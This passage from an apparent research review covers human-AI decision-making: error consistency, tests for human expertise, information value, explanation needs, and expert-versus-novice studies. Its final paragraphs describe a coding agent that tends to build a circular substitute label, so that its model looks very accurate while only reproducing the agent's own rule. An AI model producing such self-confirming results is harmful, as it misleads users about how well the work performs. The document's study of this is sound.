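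Asking participants to answer first makes the inherent potential measurable, but Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may change how people use the advice. The effect could be smaller in an interface that shows the AI's answer immediately.

### Right by luck

Inherent potential can be high even for someone who knows nothing. If the AI gets 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, a person who flips a coin will be right on about 100 of those 200, so the formula gives an inherent potential of 100 cases, or 10 percentage points. But the coin flipper will also be wrong on about 400 of the 800 cases that the AI got right. Because the coin flipper can't tell the 100 good corrections from the 400 bad ones, no interface could turn this potential into better decisions.

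A common way to correct for chance is to look at how far two sets of errors overlap. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) does this for people and image-recognition models with a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong. On its own, this share mostly reflects accuracy. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will match on 90.5% of cases even if their errors are unrelated, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Error consistency therefore subtracts the match that chance would produce:

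κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

A κ of 1 means the human and the AI err on the same cases, 0 means their errors overlap as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less often. In Hemmer's example, the human and the AI are both right or both wrong on 7 of 25 cases, compared with about 12.6 expected by chance, so κ is −0.45. The errors of real pairs tend to overlap more. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image-recognition models on unusual pictures, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models.

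κ does not distinguish a coin flipper from a skilled person who is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the AI. Both score 0 because their errors coincide with the AI's as often as chance predicts. A low value can also come from a gap in accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that κ is always 0 when one member is perfect and the other is not, however good or bad the other is. Because κ measures only how much errors overlap, an evaluator needs another way to measure what the person knows.

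One remedy is to have the person judge the same cases again a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing their earlier answers. The coin flipper will get about 50 of the 100 AI errors they got right the first time right again, while someone who knew the answers will repeat most of their correct ones. The evaluator should also compare this consistency with chance, because a person who answers "yes" to nearly everything will also repeat most answers. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) made that comparison for forensic examiners and found that a few were less consistent than good guessing would have made them.

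Repeating the same cases can reveal that a user is guessing, but not that they are applying a bad rule. A loan officer who turns down everyone with an unusual surname will give the same answers every time. Some of the applicants she refuses will happen to be ones the AI wrongly approved, so she will "correct" the same AI errors again.

### Testing for information that the AI lacks

A better test is whether the person's judgment helps predict the outcome once the AI's recommendation is known. Suppose the AI recommends approving 500 loans, and 100 of them default. If someone flips a coin to decide which loans to object to, and objects to 250, about 20% of those will default, the same rate as among the rest. But if a loan officer objects to 100 of the loans, and 40 of those default compared with 60 of the other 400, the default rate is 40% where she objected and 15% where she didn't. Her objections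 therefore contain information that the AI's recommendation lacks.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a stricter version. They test whether an expert's judgments carry information beyond all of the model's inputs, in which case no model that uses only those inputs could replace the expert entirely. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair up cases that have the same inputs, or nearly the same.
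2. Within each pair, swap the expert's two judgments with a probability of one half.
3. Count the errors in the resulting set of judgments.
4. Repeat this many times, and record how often the swapped judgments do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert relies only on the inputs and some guesswork, swapping her judgments on the two cases does not systematically change the number of errors, because nothing she used distinguishes the cases. If her real judgments nearly always contain fewer errors than the swapped ones, she must be using something beyond the inputs.

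They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The "model" was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and hemoglobin, and is far simpler than the AI systems of 2026. Admission counted as the correct decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to the hospital within 30 days of an initial discharge.

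Judged by accuracy alone, the doctors seemed replaceable by a simple rule. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The swap test showed that the doctors, though less accurate than the rule, could tell apart patients whom no rule based on the nine facts could distinguish. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients whose nine facts were identical. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, because in the rest the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the right patient and sent the right one home,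 a split that would almost never occur by chance.

Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners as an example of what the doctors may have known. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score does not include them, and a patient's record may not list them. The test can't confirm that this was the reason, nor does it show how useful the extra information is or whether doctors would still use it if they could see the score. A model that had the patient's medications might make some of the doctors' extra information redundant.

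A negative result also needs careful interpretation, because a small sample can miss real expertise. With only 100 pairs, the same data fell just short of the usual standard of significance. The decision may also affect the outcome, since a doctor who admits a patient might prevent the death that would have shown the admission was right.

Cases are hard to pair when the input is an image, because no two X-rays have the same pixels. An evaluator can instead match cases on the model's output, as in the loan example, which can reveal both information and capability asymmetry. Matching on all the inputs reveals only information asymmetry, because an expert who just makes better use of the same facts will judge identical cases alike.

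### What the information is worth

The officer's objections contained real information, since the loans she objected to had a default rate of 40%, compared with a baseline of 15%. But the lender might still be right to ignore her objections. If it turned down all 100 of those loans, it would avoid 40 defaults but lose 60 good customers. Its decisions would be less accurate, though it might make more money.

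Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a general way to calculate what a signal is worth. A signal can be a person's judgment, an AI's prediction or a single fact about the case. Its value is the best average payoff from using the signal together with the decisions already available, minus the best average payoff from those decisions alone. For the 500 loans, the calculation looks like this:

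| | Every error costs 1 | A default costs 3, a lost customer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost using the AI alone | 100 (approve all) | 300 (approve all) |
| Lowest cost using the AI and the objections | 100 (approve all) | 240 (refuse the 100) |
| Value of the objections | 0 | 60 |

The evaluator trains one statistical model to predict outcomes from the AI's output alone and another to predict them from the AI's output and the human's judgments. The evaluator then finds the best decision under each model and compares the payoffs on cases that neither model has seen. This method compares people with the best decision that the available information allows, rather than with perfect foresight. If the human's judgments were coin flips, their estimated value would be near zero. The difference in payoffs is an upper limit on what the judgments could add, because a real user will rarely combine the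 information perfectly.

Guo and colleagues show how far real users can fall short of that limit, using data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. They estimate that the predictions of an AI with about 65% accuracy contained around 65% of the total information value available. People's own judgments contained about 15%, and their AI-assisted judgments about 30%. More than half of the useful information in the AI's predictions was therefore missing from the final decisions. The method can also show what people overlook. Taking account of whether a face flickered, for instance, would have improved human judgments more than the AI's predictions, so flickering may be worth pointing out to users.

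They also tested whether this value predicts how much an AI helps people. The experiment measured what the AI could add to the human, the reverse of the officer's case. The 421 participants estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Two of the six facts about each house were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could not interpret them. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate.

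People's errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the AI that used all six facts, which had more to add, and by 6.0 with the AI that used four. That difference is too small to rely on. The difference was clearer among participants who saw an ordinary SHAP chart with highlights on the features where the AI had the most to add to human judgment. Their errors fell by 6.9 points with the six-fact AI and 5.3 with the four-fact AI. For the six-fact AI, SHAP charts without highlights did no better than no explanation. The averages imply that without the highlights, the six-fact AI helped people no more than the four-fact AI did. An AI's potential value may therefore be a poor guide to its actual benefit unless the interface directs people to that value. Guo and colleagues deliberately built the difference between the AIs into the experiment, so the experiment is a proof of concept.

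### Shared evidence and shared errors

A doctor and an AI can each be wrong alone but right together if each has part of the evidence. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor treats only patients who more likely than not have it. A finding at the bedside multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability to about 5%. The AI finds a pattern in old records that also multiplies the odds by 50. Neither finding alone justifies treatment, but if the two are independent, together they raise the probability to about 71%. The four-way comparison would show only that both the doctor and the AI missed the case.

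The same sum gives the wrong answer if the doctor's finding and the AI's both come from one blood test. The true probability is still about 5%, and a doctor who counts the test twice will treat a patient who is probably healthy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, a weak AI whose evidence overlaps moderately with the user's can make the user's decisions worse, even though its advice contains some new information. A much stronger AI makes up for the double counting. The model is theoretical, but it is based on experiments in which people did count shared evidence twice.

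Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), a separate group from the one above, claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* to have found an exact limit on how correlated the two members' errors can be. This correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both members always err on the same cases. They argue that some way of combining the two members' answers and confidence will beat both members if the correlation is below the limit, but that none will if it is above.

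Correlated errors limit the inherent potential. Suppose two team members are each right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 320 cases. At a correlation of 0.4 they disagree on 192, and at 0.8 on 64. Each is right in half of the disagreements, so always picking the right member would gain 160, 96 or 32 cases over either member alone.

The exact threshold is much less certain. For two members of equal accuracy *a*, the published formula reduces to *a*² / (1 − *a*). At 50% accuracy this gives a limit of 0.5, but at 80% it gives 3.2, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper says the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy, yet its illustration uses two members at 80% and a limit of 0.8. It also says that nearly perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, which contradicts the formula, because its limit rises with accuracy.

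The argument for impossibility also has a gap. When two members are equally accurate, any confidence signal that picks the right one in more than half of their disagreements will produce some gain. The paper's proof shows that confidence loses this ability as the correlation approaches 1, but it does not establish a cutoff well below 1.

The result also applies only to yes-or-no decisions in which both members' confidence follows bell curves of equal spread and is reasonably well calibrated. Overconfident language models may not meet the calibration condition. The theory also excludes discussion that produces an answer neither member had given, so the theorem doesn't apply to the doctor and the AI who pool their evidence.

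The tests on existing data are more encouraging than the formula. Guo, Wu and Yiu paired people with image-recognition models in 4,000 combinations. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member, while those above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. This supports the view that teams gain more when their members' errors overlap less, but a designer should not put their own accuracy figures into the formula. A designer who has collected answers and confidence ratings from both the human and the AI can check for a gain directly by fitting a rule for choosing between them on half of the cases and testing it on the other half.

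## Finding out what users know, what they ask and how they work

A lender deciding what to show its loan officers learns more about which explanations they need by collecting the questions they would ask the AI than by asking whether they want explanations. "Why did it refuse this applicant?" and "How often is it wrong about farmers?" require different information, and a SHAP chart helps only with the first.

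### The question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, turned such questions into a checklist of about 50, the XAI Question Bank. They first reviewed existing explanation methods and listed the kinds of question these could answer, such as why the AI gave a result and what would have changed it. They then added factual questions about what data the developers used, what the output means and how well the system performs, making nine categories in all.

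Next they interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products, and asked which of these questions they had heard from users. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fit the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product and put the remaining 24 in an extra group for topics such as how the system changes over time and what its technical terms mean.

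In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later matched each category of question with explanations that could answer it. The table rewords the questions for a loan officer whose AI has recommended refusing an applicant.

| Category | The officer's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What loans did the AI learn from? | The source, size and coverage of the training data, and its known gaps |
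| Output | What does this score mean, and what should I do with it? | The scope of the output and how to use it in the next step of the work |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and about whom? | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, known strengths and limits |
| How | What does it look for in general? | The most important features, or a set of rules that approximates the whole model |
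| Why | Why did it refuse her? | The features that counted most, or similar applicants it also refused |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve her, as I expected? | What kept her from approval, or typical applicants it approved |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to approve her? | The smallest changes that would reverse the result |
| How to still be this | How much debt could she pay off and still get a refusal? | The range within which the result stays the same |
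| What if | What if she borrowed $5,000 less? | The model's output for the altered application |

"What if" and "how to be that" questions are easy to confuse. In a "what if" question, the officer proposes a change and the system recalculates. A "how to be that" question requires the system to search for a change that would produce a given outcome.

People often ask "why" when they mean "why not". The IBM practitioners said that users mostly asked for reasons when they had expected a different result. One practitioner, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, had tried LIME, which ranks features much as SHAP does. LIME could identify a garment's boot cut as the reason it wouldn't sell, but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold.

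The practitioners ranked "why" questions near the top and questions about performance near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Many doubted that a single accuracy figure would help users decide what to do, and some feared that accuracy in real use would differ from accuracy in testing. This evidence is too weak to justify leaving out performance information. The practitioners all worked at one company and were describing their users' needs secondhand, and the patients in Karger's focus groups asked for accuracy information themselves.

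Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, compared the bank with what users said while they worked. They recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud as they searched museum collections with an AI image-search tool, and did not prompt them to ask for explanations. From the recordings, they added 11 questions to the bank, including what a button does, whether the system learns from the user's actions, and who is responsible for it. Some of the additions, such as which museum a picture comes from, suit image search better than lending. The researchers also found some of the original questions hard to tell apart, such as "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" A team that uses the bank should expect to reword it.

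### From questions to an interface

The question-driven process has four steps:

1. Ask users what they want to know, why they want to know it and what a good answer would look like.
2. Group the questions, choose the most important groups, and turn the users' reasons into requirements.
3. Have designers and engineers choose an explanation method for each group.
4. Build a draft, check it against the requirements and revise it.

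Liao and colleagues tried this in 2020 with a team building a system for a large hospital. A neural network trained mainly on Medicare insurance claims predicted each patient's risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. They spent the first half of each interview on how the participants already judged risk. They then asked them to imagine how an AI could help and, once they had a concrete task in mind, what they would want to know about it.

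The interviews produced 54 questions. All nine participants asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance. They rarely used the question bank's wording. For example, one participant asked what had been done for similar patients who did well, and the team classed this as a "how to be that" question.

The team drew five requirements from the participants' reasons. The interface should help clinicians notice things they might miss about a patient, choose a next step, decide whether the patient needs more of their time, judge whether a particular prediction is reliable, and feel more confident about using the system. Designing for confidence is risky, since confidence can rise without good reason.

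Users may ask the same question for several of these reasons, so a list of questions without the reasons would not show what each user needs. A doctor who asks "why" to choose a treatment needs causes she can act on, but if she asks because she doubts the prediction, she needs to see whether the system relied on an outdated record.

For "why" questions, the team chose a chart of the features that raised or lowered the patient's risk, and it put facts about the training data in a pop-up window. On performance, participants had asked which patients the system might work worse for. The engineers doubted that general statements about this would be reliable, and the team showed the uncertainty of each prediction instead. This only partly answers the question, because a model can make a wrong prediction with low uncertainty for a kind of patient that was rare in its training data. A lender with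 enough past cases could instead calculate error rates for each type of applicant.

The hardest question to answer was how to reduce a patient's risk. The team used an algorithm that finds which features, if changed, would most alter the prediction. In the first draft, it listed past emergency visits and mood disorders as risk factors to eliminate, but past visits can't be changed. One participant had already warned about such advice: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." The engineers then excluded features that can't be changed from the algorithm's suggestions. Medical experts helped the team link common suggestions to actions a clinician could take, such as ordering a vaccine for pneumonia risk or offering smokers programs for quitting.

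Even in the improved version, the algorithm's output describes only the model, as a SHAP chart does. The reason to recommend quitting therefore has to come from medical research, and the interface should make this clear.

Liao and colleagues did not describe the final system or the last round of user research because the company considered them proprietary. The case shows that interviews can expose a useless explanation before anyone builds it into a product, but there is no evidence that the finished interface led to better decisions.

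### Profiling users by knowledge and goal

A job title is a poor guide to what an explanation should contain. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) propose describing users by what they know and, separately, by what they are trying to do. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge: formal, which comes from study; instrumental, from practice with tools; and personal, from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the decision, or the wider social setting.

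Two loan officers can have the same title but know different things, which a designer would miss by classing both as experts. Suppose one has a finance degree and has studied statistics, while the other has spent 20 years in the town and knows which employers lay people off every winter. The first can probably read a chart of feature weights. The second might notice that the AI has treated a seasonal job as permanent, but only if the screen shows which facts the AI used.

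Suresh and colleagues divide users' needs into broad goals (such as understanding the model), shorter-term objectives, and the tasks that serve them. A loan officer's objective may be to make and justify a decision, while the applicant's may be to contest it. Both need to find out whether the AI relied on a mistake, so one list of the facts it used could serve both, worded differently for each. Designers who follow the research literature may overlook the applicant, because only 7 of the 58 papers the researchers examined discussed contesting a decision, while 21 discussed justifying one.

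Suresh and colleagues based the scheme on a reading of the literature and did not test whether it leads to better explanations. They suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in a study when doctors are hard to recruit, since both have formal medical knowledge. This calls for caution, because what a doctor can add to an AI may come from practice, like the Thai radiologists' knowledge of what sets off false alarms, and a study with students would miss that knowledge.

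### Measuring domain expertise

Seniority shows how many decisions someone has made, but not how well they make them. People learn from a decision when they find out the outcome. A loan officer eventually hears which approved borrowers defaulted, but she may have learned very little from twenty years of refusals, because she doesn't find out whether those applicants would have repaid. Self-ratings have a similar weakness, because someone who never hears about their errors has no reason to lower their rating.

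*Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) counted 11 physicians and pediatricians as experts and 10 medical students as novices. Both groups used two support systems to diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children. The researchers found no significant differences in how the systems affected the two groups, but with 21 participants they could have missed quite large ones. No one worked without a system, so it isn't clear how much better the experts were at this task. The paper notes that professionals without enough specialist knowledge often treat these fractures, so being a physician is weak evidence of skill in treating them.

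A more direct way is to have each user judge a set of past cases without the AI. The lender's test of what its officers could add did this, and the same data can serve both purposes. Fifty cases are enough to sort users roughly, because a score of 80% is then accurate to within about 11 percentage points. This can distinguish an officer who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 85%, but not 78% from 82%. The designer should also look at scores by type of case, since someone may be excellent on small business loans and no better than chance on farm loans.

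AI literacy needs a separate test, which can be short. A designer could show users a draft screen and ask what the 78% refers to, or whether a long bar means the feature caused the default.

### Time, stakes and the moment of advice

Two people with the same knowledge and the same question may still need different explanations because they work under different conditions. Time is the easiest condition to measure. If a radiologist reads 31 chest X-rays a day, a 30-second explanation for each would add more than 15 minutes to the day. A loan officer who spends an hour on each application could read a much longer explanation. One of the IBM practitioners said doctors cared most about an unbroken workflow.

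The IBM practitioners said that users wanted to know about the training data and the scope of the output mainly when they began to use a system, and asked for reasons later, after unexpected results. Facts about the data can therefore go into the training course and a pop-up window, which leaves the everyday screen for the case at hand.

The designer should also find out how much harm an error does. Another practitioner said that doctors tolerate many false alarms because a missed tumor can kill a patient. Such users need to know which kind of mistake the AI makes more often, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that. If users never learn how their cases turned out, they can't discover the tool's weak points by using it, so someone has to check past recommendations and tell them. Users who must defend a decision need reasons they can repeat to a customer or patient.

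In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) designed explanations for a system that diagnoses children and studied how the social situation changes what people need from them. They listed 20 pieces of information that an explanation could contain, such as the evidence against a diagnosis, other possible diagnoses and a typical case. Clinicians rated how important each piece was in seven situations. In five, the clinician explained a diagnosis to a colleague or a parent, who might agree or disagree. In the other two, the clinician received an explanation from a system that agreed or disagreed with them.

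The researchers turned the results into design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common screen-design problems. One pattern presents the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Another lists the information that would make the diagnosis more certain, which could help a doctor decide what to test next. A third shows how the system determined that a symptom was present, so a doctor can catch an error in the record. They built these patterns into a mock-up and tried it with pediatricians in a second study.

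Asking about disagreement separately was a good decision, because a clinician who disagrees with the system has to find the source of the difference, while one who agrees may need only a quick confirmation. But the system can adapt to a disagreement only if it has the clinician's own judgment, so the clinician would have to record one before seeing the advice. One limit of the method is that Schoonderwoerd and colleagues relied on published literature for the working context, which doesn't show how long a doctor at a particular clinic has for each child. Another is that ratings of importance measure what clinicians believe they need, which may differ from what helps them.

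With this information, a lender could write a specification precise enough to test. For example:

- *When:* the officer has recorded an approval and the AI recommends refusal.
- *What appears:* the three facts that counted most toward refusal, the date of each, and the AI's error rate for this type of applicant.
- *Time:* the officer can read it in 20 seconds.
- *Purpose:* the officer can find an outdated or mistaken fact.
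- *Check:* officers find more of the errors that the lender has planted in practice files than they do without the explanation.

### Questions that users don't know to ask

One objection to this approach is that people can't ask for something they don't know exists. The IBM interviews support this objection, since practitioners mentioned only three user questions about how a change in the case would affect the result. Few products could answer such questions, but practitioners saw possible uses for this feature once the researchers raised it. In the hospital project, a participant with long experience of AI asked 12 questions, while another asked only 3. A team that ranks questions by how often people ask them will favor explanations that people already know about.

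One remedy is to let people ask freely and then show them the question bank. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) did this in *Information That Matters*, where they interviewed 24 people in German. The participants had little technical knowledge of AI and were recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Each person had to decide whether an organization should adopt an AI system, either one that predicts employment or a health wristband for older people. They had 15 minutes to ask whatever they liked and another 15 to ask with the bank in front of them, and a researcher answered aloud.

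Participants who saw high risks in a system tended to ask why anyone wanted to use it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. A question bank that began with explanation algorithms could easily miss questions about why the system was wanted. Participants became more confident in their decisions after hearing the answers, but they had trouble judging how well they understood the system, so their confidence is weak evidence that they had asked the right questions.

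Designers can also show users a rough prototype, as Liao and colleagues suggest for unfamiliar systems, or watch them work, as Sipos did with the art historians. But some information should be on the screen even if nobody asks for it. If the lender's tests show that the AI is wrong twice as often about seasonal workers, the officer should see this whenever she handles an application from one.

### Letting users ask the system directly

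A conversational interface lets people ask questions while they work on a case, so the designer doesn't have to predict them all. *TalkToModel* (2022) describes a system that translates a typed question into a formal command, such as an instruction to change one feature and run the model again, and returns the result in words. The answer therefore comes from the model being explained rather than from a language model's guess about it. If the system mistranslates the question, though, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. Medical workers generally preferred the conversational interface to a dashboard.

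Users still need to know what to ask when an AI system explains itself through conversation. *ConvXAI* (2023), which describes an assistant for scientific writing, found that a list of all the available explanations was not enough for users. It concluded that the system should anticipate what a user needs and suggest a next question.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people make better use of an AI's advice. The 306 participants judged loan applications with 11 facts each, first alone and then with the AI's prediction. Some could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. Others got the same kinds through a conversation, choosing from prepared questions such as which features mattered most or what minimum change would reverse the prediction. Another version used language-model agents, which let people type freely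 and gave more fluent answers.

Conversation brought limited improvements in understanding and trust over the dashboard. People relied too much on the AI with both, and the language-model agents made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. This interpretation would fit the result. The researchers chose a task that laypeople could do, so professional loan officers might react differently. Still, designers shouldn't assume that more freedom to ask questions will make people more critical of the answers, and more fluent language models could well increase overreliance.

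A newer study, *SimXAI* (2026), reports that adding a simple layer improved both the quality of such conversations and users' understanding. The researchers gave participants questions to answer, drawn partly at random from a pool based on the question bank's categories. This tests whether people can get an answer from the system once they have a question, but not whether they would have thought of the question themselves. A lender could test this by putting known AI errors into practice cases and recording how often officers ask a question that would expose the errors.

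## How experts and novices respond to the same explanation

A lender will probably show its veteran loan officers and its trainees the same screen. Several research teams have given experts and novices the same AI system and explanations, and the two groups often used them differently.

### Spotting the AI's mistakes

One way to isolate the effect of domain knowledge is to test the same people on something they know and something they don't. Ford and Keane (2022) did this with handwritten digits in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. They recruited 96 English speakers online and showed each 21 ordinary digits and 21 in the script of Kannada, an Indian language. An image-recognition network had labeled every digit, and the explanation was the three most similar images from its training data. Before each set, participants saw a typical example of every numeral.

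The network was about 96% accurate, but Ford and Keane picked the items so that 9 of the 21 labels in each script were wrong. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each label was correct. They recognized 77% of the errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada digits. They recognized nearly 100% of the correct labels on familiar digits and 90% on Kannada digits. These percentages seem to leave out ratings in the middle of the scale. If so, when participants didn't give a Kannada error a middle rating, they accepted the wrong label more often than they rejected it.

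Participants spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts, so rushing doesn't explain why they missed the Kannada errors. They rated the similar images about as helpful for Kannada errors (3.7 out of 5) as for errors in the familiar script (3.5). Every participant saw these images, so the experiment can't show whether the images helped. Ford and Keane describe an earlier study by Kenny and colleagues that compared people with and without such images on familiar digits. The images made people judge the AI's errors as less wrong.

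Novices can also trust an AI too much when they have to decide how soon to act on its advice. In Quizbowl, a trivia game, players see or hear a question word by word, with the hardest clues first, and buzz in when they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) paired players with a search system that looked for the Wikipedia page or old quiz question most similar to the current question and suggested its subject as the answer. The system was simple, but similar ones had beaten top trivia players. The analysis covered 30 enthusiasts from an online quiz forum, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 crowd workers, who answered 600.

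The screen could show the AI's ten best guesses with scores, passages supporting its top guess, and highlights on the words that mattered most. The researchers varied at random which of these each player saw. Novices buzzed much later than experts without any of these aids, but at about the same point with them, though less accurately than experts. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the AI too much, while experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions.

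However, experts raced against other players, while novices played alone. Switching off all the help also hid the AI's guesses, so novices may have buzzed early because they saw a guess rather than because of the explanations.

### When the explanation is wrong

An AI can identify a bird correctly but explain its answer incorrectly. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how such incorrect explanations affect people with different levels of skill. They gave 136 participants a short identification test and used the scores to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 novices, who averaged 39%.

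Each participant then identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. About half saw a written description, such as one mentioning a yellow belly and a gray head. The others saw the three photographs that the AI had found most similar. The researchers chose birds so that the AI was right on six and wrong on six. In each set of six, three explanations fitted the species the AI had named and three did not. A description that didn't fit contained a factual error about that species, and a set of photographs that didn't fit included at least two birds of other species.

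| Group and explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |
| Novices, descriptions | 6% | 46% |
| Novices, photographs | 8% | 43% |

The figures for people alone are calculated from the gains Morrison and colleagues report. The AI alone was right 50% of the time, so experts working with it did better than either did alone, though the researchers don't report a significance test of the difference from the AI. Novices almost never identified a species by themselves, and nearly all their correct answers came from the AI.

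Wrong explanations reduced novices' accuracy more than experts'. Novices who saw photographs were right 49% of the time when the photographs matched the AI's answer, and 37% when they didn't. With written descriptions, novices' accuracy fell from 49% to 43%. When the photographs showed a mixture of species, novices were less likely to accept the AI's answer, even when it was right.

Photographs misled experts too, but in a different way. When experts had identified the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% if all three showed the species the AI had named. Photographs that matched the AI's answer counted as correct explanations even when that answer was wrong, and the match made the wrong answer more convincing.

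Checking whether the photographs match may work better in practice than it did in this study. Morrison and colleagues balanced the cases so that matching sets were equally common beside right and wrong answers, so a match gave no clue to whether the AI was right. An ordinary sample may well contain more matching sets beside right answers. It would also contain fewer AI errors, because the AI was right on 86% of the 1,864 test images from which the researchers chose the cases.

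They also report that novices gave up correct answers more readily than experts did, but this finding is based on very few decisions. The novices gave about 46 correct first answers in the whole study, and if these were spread evenly, the AI contradicted about 23 of them.

A wrong explanation may harm people's later work as well as the decision at hand. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Wrong written explanations made the teams less accurate, and participants then did worse when they did the task alone. A trainee who learns from an AI's explanations could pick up its mistakes in the same way.

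*Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021) found almost no difference between skill levels. Participants had to find another picture of the same kind of bird, and those who chose wrongly tried again with an AI guide showing them what to look at. Three groups, divided by initial score, corrected 52.6%, 52.9% and 54.9% of their mistakes. The groups may have performed similarly because matching two pictures depends more on careful looking than on knowing species. The figures also cover only initial mistakes, so they leave out cases in which an expert's knowledge had already led to the right answer.

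### Experts who were no better at the task

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Everyone first completed a short training module on effective praise, which connects an accomplishment to the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". They then judged whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise.

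The AI was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers fixed its accuracy at 80%. Each person judged 20 messages in each of five conditions: without the AI, with its verdict alone, and with its verdict plus written reasons, highlights or both. Without the AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%, which was not a significant difference. With the AI, the tutors averaged between 70% and 73% depending on the condition, and the others between 74% and 77%, all below the AI's own 80%.

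The table shows what happened in an average set of 20 messages when people saw the AI's verdict without an explanation. The figures are calculated from the published error rates.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that people corrected, out of 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct AI verdicts that people overruled, out of 16 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Share of disagreements in which the person was right | 29% | 31% |

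The tutors disagreed with the AI more often, but they were no better at choosing when to do so. Someone who overruled the AI at random would have been right 20% of the time. Both groups did better than that, so they had some useful knowledge, but not enough to justify overruling the AI as often as they did.

Written reasons made both groups more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Tutors overruled 16% of the AI's correct verdicts, down from 21%, but they were wrong in 75% of the cases where the AI was wrong, up from 66%. These effects largely cancelled out, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Explanations also raised the average time per message from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13.

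Chen and colleagues count some errors as overreliance that did not come from following the AI. Both groups were wrong slightly more than half the time when they judged the same kinds of message without the AI. The AI's wrong verdict alone raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the other group.

Chen and colleagues describe the results as a paradox of expertise, in which experienced tutors lose the benefit of good advice by overriding it. But the tutors weren't measurably better at this task, and they were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39). The study therefore provides little evidence about people with superior domain knowledge. It may provide more about people whose training gives them confidence in their own judgment, although the researchers didn't measure confidence.

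### Finishing the work and understanding it

Users have much more to check when an AI agent writes code and runs an analysis than when an AI gives a yes-or-no verdict. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company use the same coding agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The researchers grouped them into 8 experts and 12 novices, based on how they rated their own experience and skill in data science.

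The data did not record which employees had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct a circular one. For example, it might mark employees with long hours as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that mark from their hours. The model would look very accurate, but it would only be reproducing the agent's own rule.

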